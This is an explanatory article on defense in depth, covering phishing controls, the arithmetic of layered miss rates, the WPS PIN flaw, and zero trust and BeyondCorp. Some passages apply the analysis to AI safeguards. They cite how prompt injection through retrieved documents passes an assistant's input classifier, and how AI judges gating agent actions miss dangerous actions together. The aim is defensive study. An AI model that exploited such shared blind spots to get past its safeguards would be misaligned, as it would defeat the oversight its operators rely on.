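# Defense in depth in information security and its lessons for AI

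## What defense in depth means in computer security

Defense in depth is the practice of protecting a computer system with several controls, so that an attack does not succeed just because one of them fails. A control, or layer, is any measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack, or repairs the damage. Examples include a password check, a lock on the server room, a rule that two people must approve a large payment, and a copy of the accounts in another building. Security engineers layer their controls because they expect each one to fail at some point, through a flaw in the software, a mistake in its settings or an error by a tired employee. The practice is decades old, and developers of AI systems have adopted both the practice and its name for the safeguards around their models.

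### One phishing email at an example firm

Take a firm of 400 people that sells industrial pumps. It runs email, an order system, payroll and a file server, and it has bought the usual protections.

| Control | What it does | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Blocks traffic between the internet and the firm's own network, except the kinds its rules allow | Prevents |
| Email filter | Stops incoming mail with forged senders, known malicious links or risky attachments | Prevents |
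| Multi-factor authentication (MFA) | Requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a phone code or a hardware key, besides the password | Prevents |
| Endpoint detection and response (EDR) | Records activity on laptops and servers, raises alerts and can cut a machine off from the network | Detects and limits |
| Network segmentation | Divides the internal network into zones and restricts traffic between them | Limits |
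| Backups | Keep copies of data from which the firm can restore its systems | Repairs |

The firewall sits on the perimeter, the boundary between the firm's network and the outside. The firm's attack surface is larger and includes every point an attacker can target, such as the website, the login pages, each laptop, and each employee with an inbox.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, often a programming error, that lets an attacker do something the designers did not intend. An exploit is the code or technique that uses the flaw. Software makers issue patches to repair vulnerabilities, but firms are slow to install them. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which summarizes the telecoms company's yearly breach report, reports that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully rose from 32 days to 43. Exploited vulnerabilities have also become the most common way for attackers to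 get in. TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) reports that they account for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, compared with 13% for stolen credentials.

The attack on the pump firm instead begins with an employee, through phishing, the use of messages that pretend to come from someone trustworthy. According to *Phishing Guidance* (2023), a joint guide from the American security agencies CISA, NSA, FBI and MS-ISAC, phishing mainly aims to steal login details or get malware (hostile software) onto a machine. A clerk in the accounts department receives a message about an overdue invoice. It could serve either aim, because it carries a document and a link to a copy of the firm's login page.

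The firewall does nothing to stop it. A firm that wants customers has to accept mail from strangers, so the rules let mail through.

The email filter is the first control that can stop the attack. It checks the sending server against rules that the owner of the sender's domain has published under a standard called DMARC. It also compares links with lists of known malicious sites and can refuse risky file types such as .exe, even when the files are mislabelled as .doc. An attacker with a newly registered domain can pass the sender check and appear on no list. Stricter settings would help, but *Phishing attacks*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that a filter that blocks all suspicious mail will lose some legitimate mail, while one that moves it to a junk folder still lets people click on it there. An attacker can also bypass the filter by sending the same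 story as a text message. Verizon (2026) found that voice and text messages had a median click rate 40% higher than email in phishing simulations.

So the message reaches the clerk, whose job includes opening invoices. The NCSC says that no training can teach people to spot every phishing email. It also advises against punishing those who click, because frightened staff do not report their mistakes, and a report may be the firm's first sign of an attack.

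Suppose the clerk follows the link and types in a password. If the login required only a password, the attacker could now log in. A second login factor may prevent that, depending on its kind. If it is a six-digit code, the attacker can ask for it on the fake page too and enter it on the real one. If it is an "approve" button on a phone, the attacker can send repeated requests until the clerk presses it by accident or in frustration. The American agencies therefore recommend login keys that follow the FIDO standard. These keys tie each login to the real site's web address, so a fake page at another address collects nothing useful.

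Suppose instead that the clerk opens the document, which contains an exploit for a flaw in the word processor. The exploit fails if the firm has installed the patch. Otherwise, the malware runs with the clerk's rights. Least privilege, the rule of giving each user or program only the access its task requires, then limits the damage. If the clerk lacks administrator rights, malware running under the clerk's account cannot switch off the security software unless the attacker has a second exploit to gain those rights.

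The word processor now starts a command-line program, which contacts an unfamiliar server. IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* describes EDR as software that continuously collects data from every machine on the network and analyzes it for threats that got past antivirus software. Because opening an invoice doesn't normally cause this behavior, EDR may raise an alert or isolate the laptop at once. An attacker whose malware imitates ordinary office work may escape notice and try lateral movement, the spread from the first compromised machine or account to others. Because the network is segmented, the laptop can reach mail and the order system from the office zone, but not payroll or the server that holds the backups. Cisco's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* describes the two controls as complementary, since segmentation limits how far malware can travel and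 EDR can isolate the infected machine before the malware tries to leave its zone.

If all of these controls fail and the attacker encrypts the order system for ransom, the firm wipes the machines and restores them from backup, losing a few days of work. Backups don't help with data the attacker has already copied, so this last control limits only part of the harm.

NCSC describes a similar real case. A financial company of about 4,000 employees received 1,800 emails carrying variants of the Dridex malware, disguised as an urgent invoice. A filtering service stopped 1,750 of them. Of the 50 that reached inboxes, staff ignored or reported 36 and clicked on 14. In 13 of those 14 cases, the malware failed to install because the devices were up to date. It installed once, but the company detected and blocked its attempt to contact its operator, then seized the device and cleaned it within a few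 hours.

The example illustrates layering well, but it is a fairly favorable one. The agency chose it to show layering at work, and the campaign did not target particular people. The thirteen launches also all failed for the same reason, which was that the machines had up-to-date software. If the attackers had had an exploit for a flaw that had no patch yet, up-to-date software would have protected none of the fourteen machines.

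### Preventing, detecting, limiting, repairing

The last column of the table matters as much as the number of rows. A firm could buy six preventive controls and still have no way to learn that an attacker had passed them all, because preventive controls usually fail silently. An email filter that misses a bad email, for example, delivers it in the same way as the good ones. Detection reveals the failure, limits give the firm time to act on it, and repair gets the business running again.

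Firms do rely on one function at the expense of others. Reed's *Insights from CISA's red team findings and the evolution of EDR* discusses a test in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA played the attacker against an American critical infrastructure organization. The organization relied heavily on EDR and lacked network-level protections. It had the function in the fourth row of the pump firm's table, but too little of those in the first and fifth.

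### From the battlefield to the NSA

In military usage, defense in depth means deliberately giving up ground to wear down an attacker. The commander spreads troops and fortifications far behind the front line so that a break in the line doesn't lose the battle. As the attacker advances, its supply lines stretch and it takes losses at each successive position, and the defender can counterattack once the advance has slowed. The Red Army fought this way at Kursk in 1943.

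The Pentagon brought the phrase into computing around 2000. Jackson (2001), an engineer who had written a brochure on the subject for the Joint Staff, quoted its central analogy in a letter to a security mailing list. The brochure compared defense in depth to a medieval castle, with its ditches, rings of walls and towers, and drew two principles from it, to add and strengthen barriers and to provide means of fighting back. Jackson thought the second principle needed more attention.

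In a June 2000 memorandum, the US Department of Defense (2000) directed its components to adopt a defense-in-depth strategy and assigned the National Security Agency (NSA) to lead work on the technical framework behind it. The memorandum's definition of defense in depth includes the caution that, because systems connect to one another, no single system is adequately secure unless all the systems connected to it are. Much of the memorandum's practical advice still concerned the perimeters of well-defined "enclaves". Zero trust, the later doctrine of checking each request wherever it comes from, would challenge this emphasis on perimeters.

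The NSA set out its own scheme in *Defense in Depth*, a short undated paper that became a standard reference. The paper divides the work among people, technology and operations. People covers management commitment, training, clear responsibilities and physical security. Technology covers choosing and arranging products. Operations covers the daily work of installing patches, maintaining access lists, watching for attacks and recovering from them. The pump firm's six controls are nearly all technology, and they depend on people and operations. For example, an EDR alert at two in the morning does little good if nobody reads it until nine.

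The paper also pairs a first and second line of defense for each class of attack. Against an attack over the network, the first line defends the network's boundary and the second defends the individual computer. Against an insider, physical and personnel security come first, then access controls and audit. Against tampering with software before delivery, trusted development and distribution come first, then integrity checks while the software runs. Each mechanism must present "unique obstacles to the adversary" and should combine protection with detection.

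According to a later NSA web page, an adversary who breaks one barrier will promptly meet another, and then another, "until the attack ends". On a battlefield, an attack ends because the attacker runs out of soldiers, fuel or momentum. A failed phishing email costs its sender almost nothing, and the sender can soon try again. The military idea therefore applies to computer security only to the extent that the layers themselves place some burden on the attacker. *Defense in Depth* suggests two such burdens: a higher risk of detection, and penetrations that become too expensive to attempt. Both depend on someone monitoring the system and on the attacker having something to lose.

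### The older design principles

The engineering ideas predate the slogan by a quarter of a century. Jerome Saltzer worked on Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once, and in 1974 published five design principles drawn from it, as *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts. A year later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), expanded the list to eight:

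- Economy of mechanism: keep the design as small and simple as possible, so that people can inspect it.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: rely on secret keys and passwords, never on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, held apart.
- Least privilege: let each program and user work with the smallest set of rights that will do the job.
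- Least common mechanism: minimize the machinery that all users share and depend on.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

Saltzer and Schroeder needed design principles because no one knew how to build a system without flaws, which is also the reason for layering defenses. Layering is not on their list, but separation of privilege comes closest, and multi-factor authentication descends from it. Least privilege also serves part of the same purpose, since they saw it as a rationale for where to put internal "firewalls".

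Defense in depth is in tension with economy of mechanism, the principle of keeping designs simple. Every added control is more software with its own flaws, so it can enlarge the attack surface that the existing controls were meant to guard. EDR is a particular concern because it runs with high privileges on every machine it protects.

They were also cautious about detection. They observed that an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet will not keep a thief out, but the owner will find the cabinet broken. A computer seldom shows such visible damage, and a clever intruder can undo the changes and alter the records of them. Detection therefore needs its own protection, such as sending the logs to a machine the intruder cannot reach.

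### Redundancy, accidents and opponents

Defense in depth is easily confused with redundancy, which means keeping two copies of the same thing. If the pump firm puts a second firewall of the same make, with the same rules, behind its first, it is much better protected against hardware failure but hardly better protected against an attacker with an exploit for that make, because the same exploit will open both. One of the definitions in *defense-in-depth*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, specifies "heterogeneous" technologies, so that one catches the attacks another has missed. The NSA paper's example, a pair of nested firewalls at the outer and inner boundaries, is less carefully chosen, though the paper partly addresses the problem by adding that the inner ones may apply finer rules.

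Redundancy works well against accidents such as fire, flood and worn-out disks. If two disks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same month about once in 10,000 months. This calculation doesn't apply to an intruder who wants to destroy the data, because they can delete it from both disks with one stolen administrator password.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that careful design can make the accidental bypass of a safeguard as improbable as one likes, but that it would be ill-advised to rely on such a safeguard where another user may attack it systematically. They excluded features that only prevent mistakes from their definition of protection.

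The difference affects what a layer's miss rate, the share of attacks it fails to stop, can predict. Suppose the pump firm's email filter has a miss rate of 1%. That is a fair forecast for mail sent without any knowledge of the filter. But an attacker who buys the same filter can test drafts against it in private until one gets through, then send only that one. For that message the miss rate is 100%, even though the filter hasn't changed. Not every attacker takes the trouble, and a mass mailing like the Dridex campaign behaves more like a random hazard than a targeted attack. But the usual arithmetic for a stack of layers multiplies together miss rates that come from attacks not tailored to the defences.

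## The argument that layers multiply, and its five premises

Suppose a firm runs three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first layer. The second stops 90 of those, and the third stops nine of the remaining ten. One attack in 1,000 succeeds, so the joint miss rate is 0.1%, although none of the layers is especially good.

This multiplication is the usual quantitative case for defense in depth, and writers on AI safeguards have adopted it. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) finds the same reasoning behind the checks that developers place in front of an AI agent's actions. By that reasoning, if a set of fixed rules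 misses 13.4% of dangerous actions and a model acting as judge misses 10.5%, the two together should miss about 1.4%.

The argument needs five premises:

- (A) Every attack must pass every layer.
- (B) The layers miss different attacks.
- (C) Attackers get few tries, or each try is costly.
- (D) Getting past one layer gives the defender a chance to notice and act.
- (E) A new layer adds no weakness of its own.

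The 0.1% figure for a single attack depends on premises A, B and E. C and D matter when a firm wants to know its chances over a year, because the same attacker may come back many times.

### Attacks that never meet a layer (A)

The pump firm's email filter can't stop a fraudulent text message. Against that attack, the firm has one fewer layer than it lists, and the filter's miss rate doesn't belong in the calculation.

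Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through a similar case, with illustrative detection rates, for an AI assistant that answers questions from an insurer's documents. When a user types a malicious instruction, the model complies 40% of the time, the input classifier misses 30% and the output filter misses 50%, so 6% of such attacks succeed. When the instruction is in a document that the assistant retrieves, 42% succeed against the same three layers, because the input classifier checks what the user types and hardly ever sees the document, and the model is easier to fool this way. A request for records the user has no right to see passes all three layers every time, because none of them checks the user's permissions. Only access control on the documents stops it.

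A firm therefore has a different stack for each kind of attack, and an attacker can pick the kind that meets the fewest layers.

### Layers that miss the same attacks (B)

In the opening example, the second layer stopped 90% of the attacks that reached it. Such a rate normally comes from tests on attacks in general, but the attacks that reach the second layer have all got past the first. If they are also harder than average for the second layer to stop, it will stop fewer than 90% of them.

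A small overlap is enough to spoil the result. Suppose 1% of attacks fall in a blind spot common to all three layers, perhaps because all three rely on the same list of known malicious sites. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss about 9.09% of those outside the blind spot. If the layers miss independently there, then:

joint miss rate = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0909³ ≈ 0.0107

The joint miss rate is then 1.07%, more than ten times the predicted 0.1%. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the problem, since each still has a miss rate of exactly 10%. A fourth layer with the same blind spot lowers the joint miss rate only to 1.01%, and adding more such layers can never bring it below 1%.

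Yang offers a way to express the loss: count how many independent layers would produce the joint miss rate that the stack actually has. When all layers have the same miss rate, this is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the single one. Here it comes to 1.97, so the firm has paid for three layers and received slightly less than two. (Two AI judges in Yang's own tests, each missing 10.5% of dangerous actions, missed 5.2% together, where multiplication predicted 1.1%.)

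The blind spot is an extreme case, because every layer misses everything in it. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply a more general formula from research on software reliability to two intrusion detection systems, programs that watch for hostile activity:

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the overall miss rates of systems A and B, and θ_A and θ_B are their chances of missing one particular attack. The last term, the covariance, is positive when attacks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, zero when an attack's difficulty for A is unrelated to its difficulty for B, and negative when attacks that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. In the table below, half of all attacks are type 1 and half are type 2, and every layer misses 10% of attacks overall.

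| Pair of layers | Misses of type 1 | Misses of type 2 | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if attackers send only the type that works better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | 1% and 1% | 19% and 19% | 1.81% | 3.61% |
| Unrelated | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Opposite weaknesses | 1% and 19% | 19% and 1% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The layers in the bottom row do better than independent layers would. They also hold up in the last column, which matters because attackers control the mix of attacks, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. Two layers with the same weakness do worse once attackers discover it, but if the layers have opposite weaknesses, attackers gain nothing by switching to another type of attack.

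The best layer to add may therefore be a fairly unreliable one, if it doesn't share the other layers' blind spot. Two of the 10% layers with the common blind spot together miss 1.82% of attacks. Adding a third such layer reduces this to 1.07%. Adding instead a layer that misses 30% of attacks, but no more often inside the blind spot than outside it, reduces it to 0.55%. Dung and Mai draw the same lesson for AI safety research, and would often fund a less reliable technique that fails in different circumstances ahead of a more reliable one that fails when the others do. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) calls for successive barriers that are "diverse in nature", with a mix of technical, operational and organizational barriers. It also warns that engineers cannot infer the trustworthiness of a whole system from that of its parts.

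Some designers acknowledge the overlap and correct for it with a single number. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, arrives at a joint bypass rate of 0.045% for independent layers, then blends the independent result with the rate of the worst layer:

correlated rate = (independent rate)^(1−ρ) × (worst layer's rate)^ρ

Here ρ is an assumed correlation between 0 and 1. For three layers that each miss 10%, a ρ of 0.5 gives a combined miss rate of 1%, close to that of the blind spot model. For ten such layers, the blend gives about 0.0003%, while the blind spot model still gives 1%. The blend makes each extra layer look worthwhile for any ρ below 1 because of the formula's shape, not because of anything known about the layers. Before relying on a tenth layer, a designer would need to know whether some attacks pass all of the first nine.

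### Repeated tries and feedback (C)

Even a true joint miss rate of 0.1% protects a firm only for a while. If each try has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. For ten tries it is 1%, and for 5,000 it is more than 99%. The tries have to differ, because a filter with fixed rules treats identical emails the same way, but varying an email takes little effort.

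Overlap between layers makes this worse. An attacker needs 693 tries for an even chance of getting through a stack that misses 0.1% of attacks, but only 65 if the stack misses 1.07%. One success also usually leads to more. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until the defender closes it.

These figures assume that the attacker learns nothing from a failed try. Suppose an attack has three parts, one for each layer: a sender address for the email filter, a login page for the second factor and a piece of malware for the EDR. The attacker has ten versions of each part, and one version of each works. If the attacker learns only whether the whole attack succeeded, they may have to try all 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. If they can test each layer separately, they can find a working address, keep it and move on to the login page, so they need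 at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 tries. A fourth layer of this kind would raise the maximum from 1,000 to 10,000 in the first case, but only from 30 to 40 in the second.

Attackers get this sort of feedback from error messages, differences in response time, or their own copy of a product. The total search effort is the sum of the effort for each part only if the parts are separate. If changing the malware also changes how the email filter scores the attachment, the attacker has to redo earlier work, and the total rises back toward the product.

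A flaw in Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS) shows the size of the effect. The Wi-Fi Alliance introduced WPS in 2007 to make home networks easier to configure. In one of its modes, a device joins by proving that it has the router's eight-digit PIN. The last digit is a checksum of the other seven, so there are 10 million valid PINs. In *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup*, Viehböck (2011) pointed out that the protocol checks the PIN in two halves. If the first four digits are wrong, the router sends a failure message before checking the rest.

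An attacker can therefore find the first half in at most 10,000 tries. The second half has only three unknown digits, so it takes at most 1,000 more. This cuts the maximum number of tries from 10 million to 11,000. At Viehböck's 1.3 seconds per try, 11,000 tries take just under four hours, while 10 million would take about 150 days. In Viehböck's published sample run, the program found the PIN after roughly 2,300 guesses and printed the network's 61-character passphrase.

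The same arithmetic applies to any checks that an attacker can pass one at a time, although the two halves of a PIN aren't layers in the ordinary sense.

Limiting the number of guesses helped less than one might expect. CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) reports that many routers had no lockout. The manufacturer Technicolor locked its routers for five minutes after five wrong guesses, and its own test put the full search at about eight days. Viehböck calculated that an hour's lockout after every five guesses would stretch the attack to 92 days, and thought a determined attacker might still manage it, since routers run for months. If the routers had checked the PIN in one piece, the same lockout would have stretched the full search to nearly 230 years. The lockout was a reasonable control, but it depended on there being many PINs to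 try, and the failure message had already greatly reduced that number.

### Noticing the intruder in time (D)

A lockout limits tries automatically. Detection can also limit them, if someone throws the attacker out.

Suppose an attacker has passed the first of the three 10% layers, and each further try has a 1% chance of passing the other two. Suppose also that the firm notices 5% of the failed tries and removes the attacker for good when it does. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or 17%, however many times they try. If the firm notices half of the failed tries, the chance drops to 2%. If it notices none, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to get through eventually. Better detection can therefore help the firm more than a modest improvement in the layers.

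The calculation assumes that an alert reaches someone with the authority to act, and that an attacker who is removed stays out. One who returns the next day through a different employee's account gets another 17% chance. The calculation also assumes some time between layers. A burglar who has climbed the fence still has to cross the yard, but a malicious message may clear three automated checks in under a second. NIST similarly notes that without early signs of trouble, a defender may lose the option of starting with a mild response and escalating if it fails.

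### Weaknesses that a new layer brings (E)

WPS was a convenience feature, but it shows how an addition can undo an existing protection. A long Wi-Fi passphrase is a strong control, but manufacturers added a second way in, guarded by a short PIN, and left it on by default in every device Viehböck could examine. Siles (2011), in *Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN Brute Force Vulnerability*, called it a "kind of backdoor" because it exposed even a very long passphrase. Attackers did not need to pass the passphrase check, so premise A failed as well.

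Besides having flaws of their own, security products raise false alarms, and each added layer raises more. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates three detectors that each flag 5% of harmless events and together flag 14.3%. In the simulation 2% of events are attacks, so every 1,000 events produce about 140 false alarms and 20 real ones. Premise D depends on whoever reads the alerts finding the real ones.

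The model also contains a layer that lowers the share of attacks caught. The three detectors, with some help from AI, catch 98.4% of attacks. A human analyst then checks every alarm and dismisses nearly all of the false ones, but also 10% of the real ones, so the share caught falls to 88.5%. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that without the analyst the firm would act on every alarm automatically and correctly. But the mechanism is general, because a reviewer who can cancel other layers' alarms may reduce the number of attacks caught, while a detector that can only raise alarms never does. The firm may well accept this trade, since it could not operate if it stopped for 140 false alarms in every 1,000 events.

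The same worry came up in the physical protection of nuclear plants after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts urged Congress to add guards. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argued that more guards might produce less security. The insider threat alone could have this effect, since every guard holds keys and knows the routines. If each has a 0.1% chance of working for the thieves, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one guard in a force of 100 does. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, took the argument seriously and added effects on morale, for which interviews at American plants gave some evidence. Bunn still concluded that these problems showed only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit.

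NIST similarly says that diversity in technical controls makes a design more complex and its behavior harder to predict, and that it may cost more than it is worth. It also says that defense in depth keeps one failure from leading to an unacceptable loss, but doesn't keep that failure from causing a different loss.

### What layering still buys

None of the five premises holds perfectly in practice. Defenders of layering can concede this and still point out that the stack with the common blind spot misses only 1.07% of attacks, while a single layer misses 10%. That is a ninefold improvement, which few firms could achieve by improving a single control. Extra layers are useless only when all the layers fail on exactly the same attacks. In that case, as Dung and Mai note, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time are no better than one.

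Experiments on software support the reply. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether 27 versions of a program, written independently from one specification, would also fail independently. Their failures coincided more often than independence would predict. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) used the same data to calculate how often three versions would fail if they decided by majority vote. On average, a single version failed about 700 times in a million tests, and a trio would have failed about 37 times. The trio was therefore about 19 times more reliable than a single version, although independent failures would have brought its count below two.

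That is encouraging, with two reservations. The tests used a fixed set of inputs, and nobody was searching for the ones on which two versions failed together. An attacker who finds the 1% blind spot can send only those inputs, and the ninefold improvement then disappears. The gain also varied a good deal. In a second experiment that Littlewood and colleagues examined, the trio was only two to five times more reliable under four of the six test conditions, and the gain tended to shrink as the individual versions got better.

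The other part of the reply is that layering has no good alternative. Dung and Mai argue that catastrophic risks call for extremely high reliability, and that no single AI safety technique comes close to providing it. The argument also applies to ordinary computer security. If a firm drops its second layer because it overlaps with the first, the first layer still misses 10% of attacks.

How to spend a fixed budget remains an open question. In 1997 the software engineer Les Hatton argued that three programs of ordinary quality would be more reliable than one excellent program built with the same effort. Littlewood and colleagues later concluded that this may or may not be true in a given case, and that nobody can tell without measuring how much the programs' failures overlap. A security team faces the same decision when it chooses between adding a third product and better maintaining the first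 two, and it usually lacks that measurement.

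## From trusted networks to zero trust

Overlap between layers matters only for attacks that meet more than one of them. For decades, most organizations guarded the boundary of a network whose machines largely trusted one another. Premise A, that every attack must pass every layer, often failed in this design because an intruder who crossed the boundary once met few further checks. Zero trust is meant to fix this by checking each request for a resource, wherever on the network it comes from.

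### A hard shell around a soft center

Ranum (1992), in *A Network Firewall*, considered it unacceptable to connect a company's private network to the internet without a firewall at the gateway. Guarding one gateway was easier than securing every machine behind it. Cheswick (1990), in *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway*, reported that researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories often installed an operating system on their workstations and then forgot about it. A sweep of 1,300 internal machines found more than 300 with at least one known security hole. At that rate, an intruder who tried ten machines at random would have had a 93% chance of finding a vulnerable one.

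The gateway did protect these machines from the Internet worm of 1988, a program that spread by itself from computer to computer, because the gateway ran neither of the two programs that the worm exploited. The network also had a second, unguarded link to the outside, but luckily the few machines configured to use it shut down before the worm got across. Cheswick described the arrangement as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". He recognized that the worm could have spread from an infected gateway to the machines inside, whose own defenses the gateway had left untested.

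Cheswick's solution used layers of defense, but nearly all of them were at the network's perimeter. AT&T put an outer machine on the internet, assuming someone might break into it, and let it reach the internal network only through a second machine that offered three narrow services.

In 2001 Jon Measham, who worked for Britain's Royal Mail, coined the word "de-perimeterization" for removing the boundary between an organization and the outside world. The Jericho Forum, which Royal Mail helped to found, took up the idea. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's main guidance on zero trust, credits the Forum's work in 2004 with publicizing it. The Forum wanted organizations to place less trust in a machine's location on the network and to stop relying on one fixed defense around a large part of the network.

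The name "zero trust" came from Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) quotes an old industry saying that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft inside, and argues that security staff should trust internal traffic no more than traffic from the internet. He recommends securing access to every resource regardless of location, strictly enforcing least privilege, and inspecting and logging all traffic.

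Kindervag's main example is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software for credit bureaus. Cummings had access to the passwords of the bureaus' clients and sold credit reports to a criminal group. The thefts continued for two years after Cummings left and affected about 30,000 people. Ford Motor Credit, one of the clients, eventually noticed them, partly from its bills. The case supports logging and least privilege more than distrust of the internal network. The thieves apparently used valid client passwords, so a password check alone would have let them in from any network, though a check on the device might have stopped them.

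### How the Aurora attackers got around the perimeter

In December 2009 Google detected an intrusion into its corporate systems, later known as Operation Aurora, in which the attackers stole intellectual property. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reported that at least twenty other large companies had been similarly attacked. *"Aurora" Response Recommendations* (Stamos, 2010) describes the usual course of the attacks, based on investigations at several victims.

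The attacker tricked an employee, often in an overseas office, into visiting a malicious website. The site installed malware through a browser flaw that had no patch yet, and the malware contacted the attacker's server. The attacker used credentials found on the machine to gain wider rights on the company's Windows network, then tried to copy its password database. With a cracked password, the attacker could log in through the company's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that gives a remote computer access to the internal network. From there the attacker went after source code, customer data or production systems.

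A firewall did little to stop either connection in this attack. The first went out from an employee's browser, as thousands of legitimate connections do every day. The later one came in through the VPN with an employee's password. Stamos found that the attackers preferred the VPN to their own malware's connection. All the victims in the investigation had company-wide antivirus software, but it prevented neither the first infection nor its spread.

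### How BeyondCorp works

Google built BeyondCorp to replace its trusted internal network. BeyondCorp's public page, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, traces the project to the Aurora attack. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) dates the rethink to 2011 and doesn't mention the attack. It gives other reasons: employees worked from cafés and on phones, contractors needed only a few internal resources, company services were moving to the cloud, and infected laptops regularly came inside the perimeter. These reasons also apply to many firms that no foreign intelligence service would target.

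The system starts with an inventory of devices. Ward and Beyer explain in *BeyondCorp* (2014) that only devices Google buys and manages can reach its internal applications. Each device has a certificate, a digital credential with a matching private key. The certificate identifies the device and points to a record of its condition that Google keeps up to date, but it does not grant access by itself. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues report in *BeyondCorp* (2016) that the inventory drew on more than 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day.

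Google identifies users separately. Its user database is linked to personnel records and changes when someone joins, leaves or moves to a new role. A central login page checks the password and a second factor, then issues a short-lived token that proves the user has logged in.

Another program sorts devices into trust tiers, and each application requires a minimum tier. A laptop that lacks some minor patches may drop to a middle tier and lose access to some business applications. If it lacks a critical patch or reports an infection, it can reach only the services that repair it. Google can bar a stolen laptop from everything. Devices in higher tiers get credentials that expire sooner because those devices can reach more sensitive data.

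All these facts come together at the access proxy, a gateway that faces the internet and stands in front of the applications. An employee at a desk in a Google office goes through the same proxy as one in an airport, because the office network gives access to little more than the internet and a few basic services. Ward and Beyer follow an engineer who opens a tool for reviewing code:

1. The laptop presents its certificate to the proxy.
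2. The proxy doesn't recognize the user and redirects the browser to the login page.
3. The engineer logs in with both factors and returns to the proxy with a token.
4. The proxy checks that the user belongs to the engineering group and has a high enough trust level, and that the device is managed, in good standing and also trusted enough.
5. If every check passes, the proxy forwards the request. If one fails, it refuses.

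The proxy repeats step 4 for every request. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains that the proxy enforces only broad rules, while the application behind it handles finer ones, such as whether a user may change a particular item. Central rules also let Google react fast. When attackers could exploit a flaw in plugins shipped with Chrome, Google sent every outdated browser to a page with update instructions, and the new rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

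Google moved its staff in stages. It first made each application available through the proxy to people outside the office, and later sent everyone through it. Meanwhile, a program on each device compared the device's traffic with the rules of the new office network. At first it only logged the traffic that the rules would block. If more than 99.99% of a device's traffic complied over 30 days, the program began to block traffic that broke the rules, though users could switch blocking off if they needed to. After 30 successful days of blocking, Google could move the device to the new network. Each exception had a named owner and an expiry date. During the move, Google also found services that it had supposedly shut down. Tishbi and colleagues say that it took several years to get most of the basics in place.

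In principle, BeyondCorp would have made Aurora much harder to complete. The malicious website would still have infected the laptop, but the laptop should have had no direct route to the server holding the password database. A cracked password would have been of little use without a second factor and a managed device. The attacker would still have had access to whatever the first victim was allowed to use. It is unclear whether Google suffered fewer intrusions afterward, because neither Ward and Beyer nor Tishbi and colleagues give figures from before and after.

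### NIST's definition and seven tenets

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of concepts meant to leave as little doubt as possible when systems enforce "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions", on a network that the organization treats as already compromised. A zero trust architecture is an organization's cybersecurity plan based on these concepts. It covers the relationships between components, the planning of workflows and the access policies. Their seven tenets describe an ideal, and they accept that an organization may not fully implement them all:

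1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. The organization secures all communication, whatever network it crosses.
3. It grants access to each resource separately and for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs.
4. It decides on access by a dynamic policy that considers the user's identity, the application and the state of the device, and may also consider behavior and circumstances such as the time.
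5. It monitors and measures the integrity and security of all its own and associated devices and software.
6. It authenticates and authorizes dynamically, and strictly enforces both before allowing access.
7. It collects as much information as possible about its assets, network and communications, and uses it to improve security.

Although the definition refers to decisions per request, the third tenet refers to sessions and allows the evaluation to have happened "sometime recently". BeyondCorp is stricter than the third tenet because it checks every request.

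Two components carry out the policy. The policy decision point decides whether to allow access, and the policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection. The decision point has two parts, a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which sends the resulting commands to the enforcement point.

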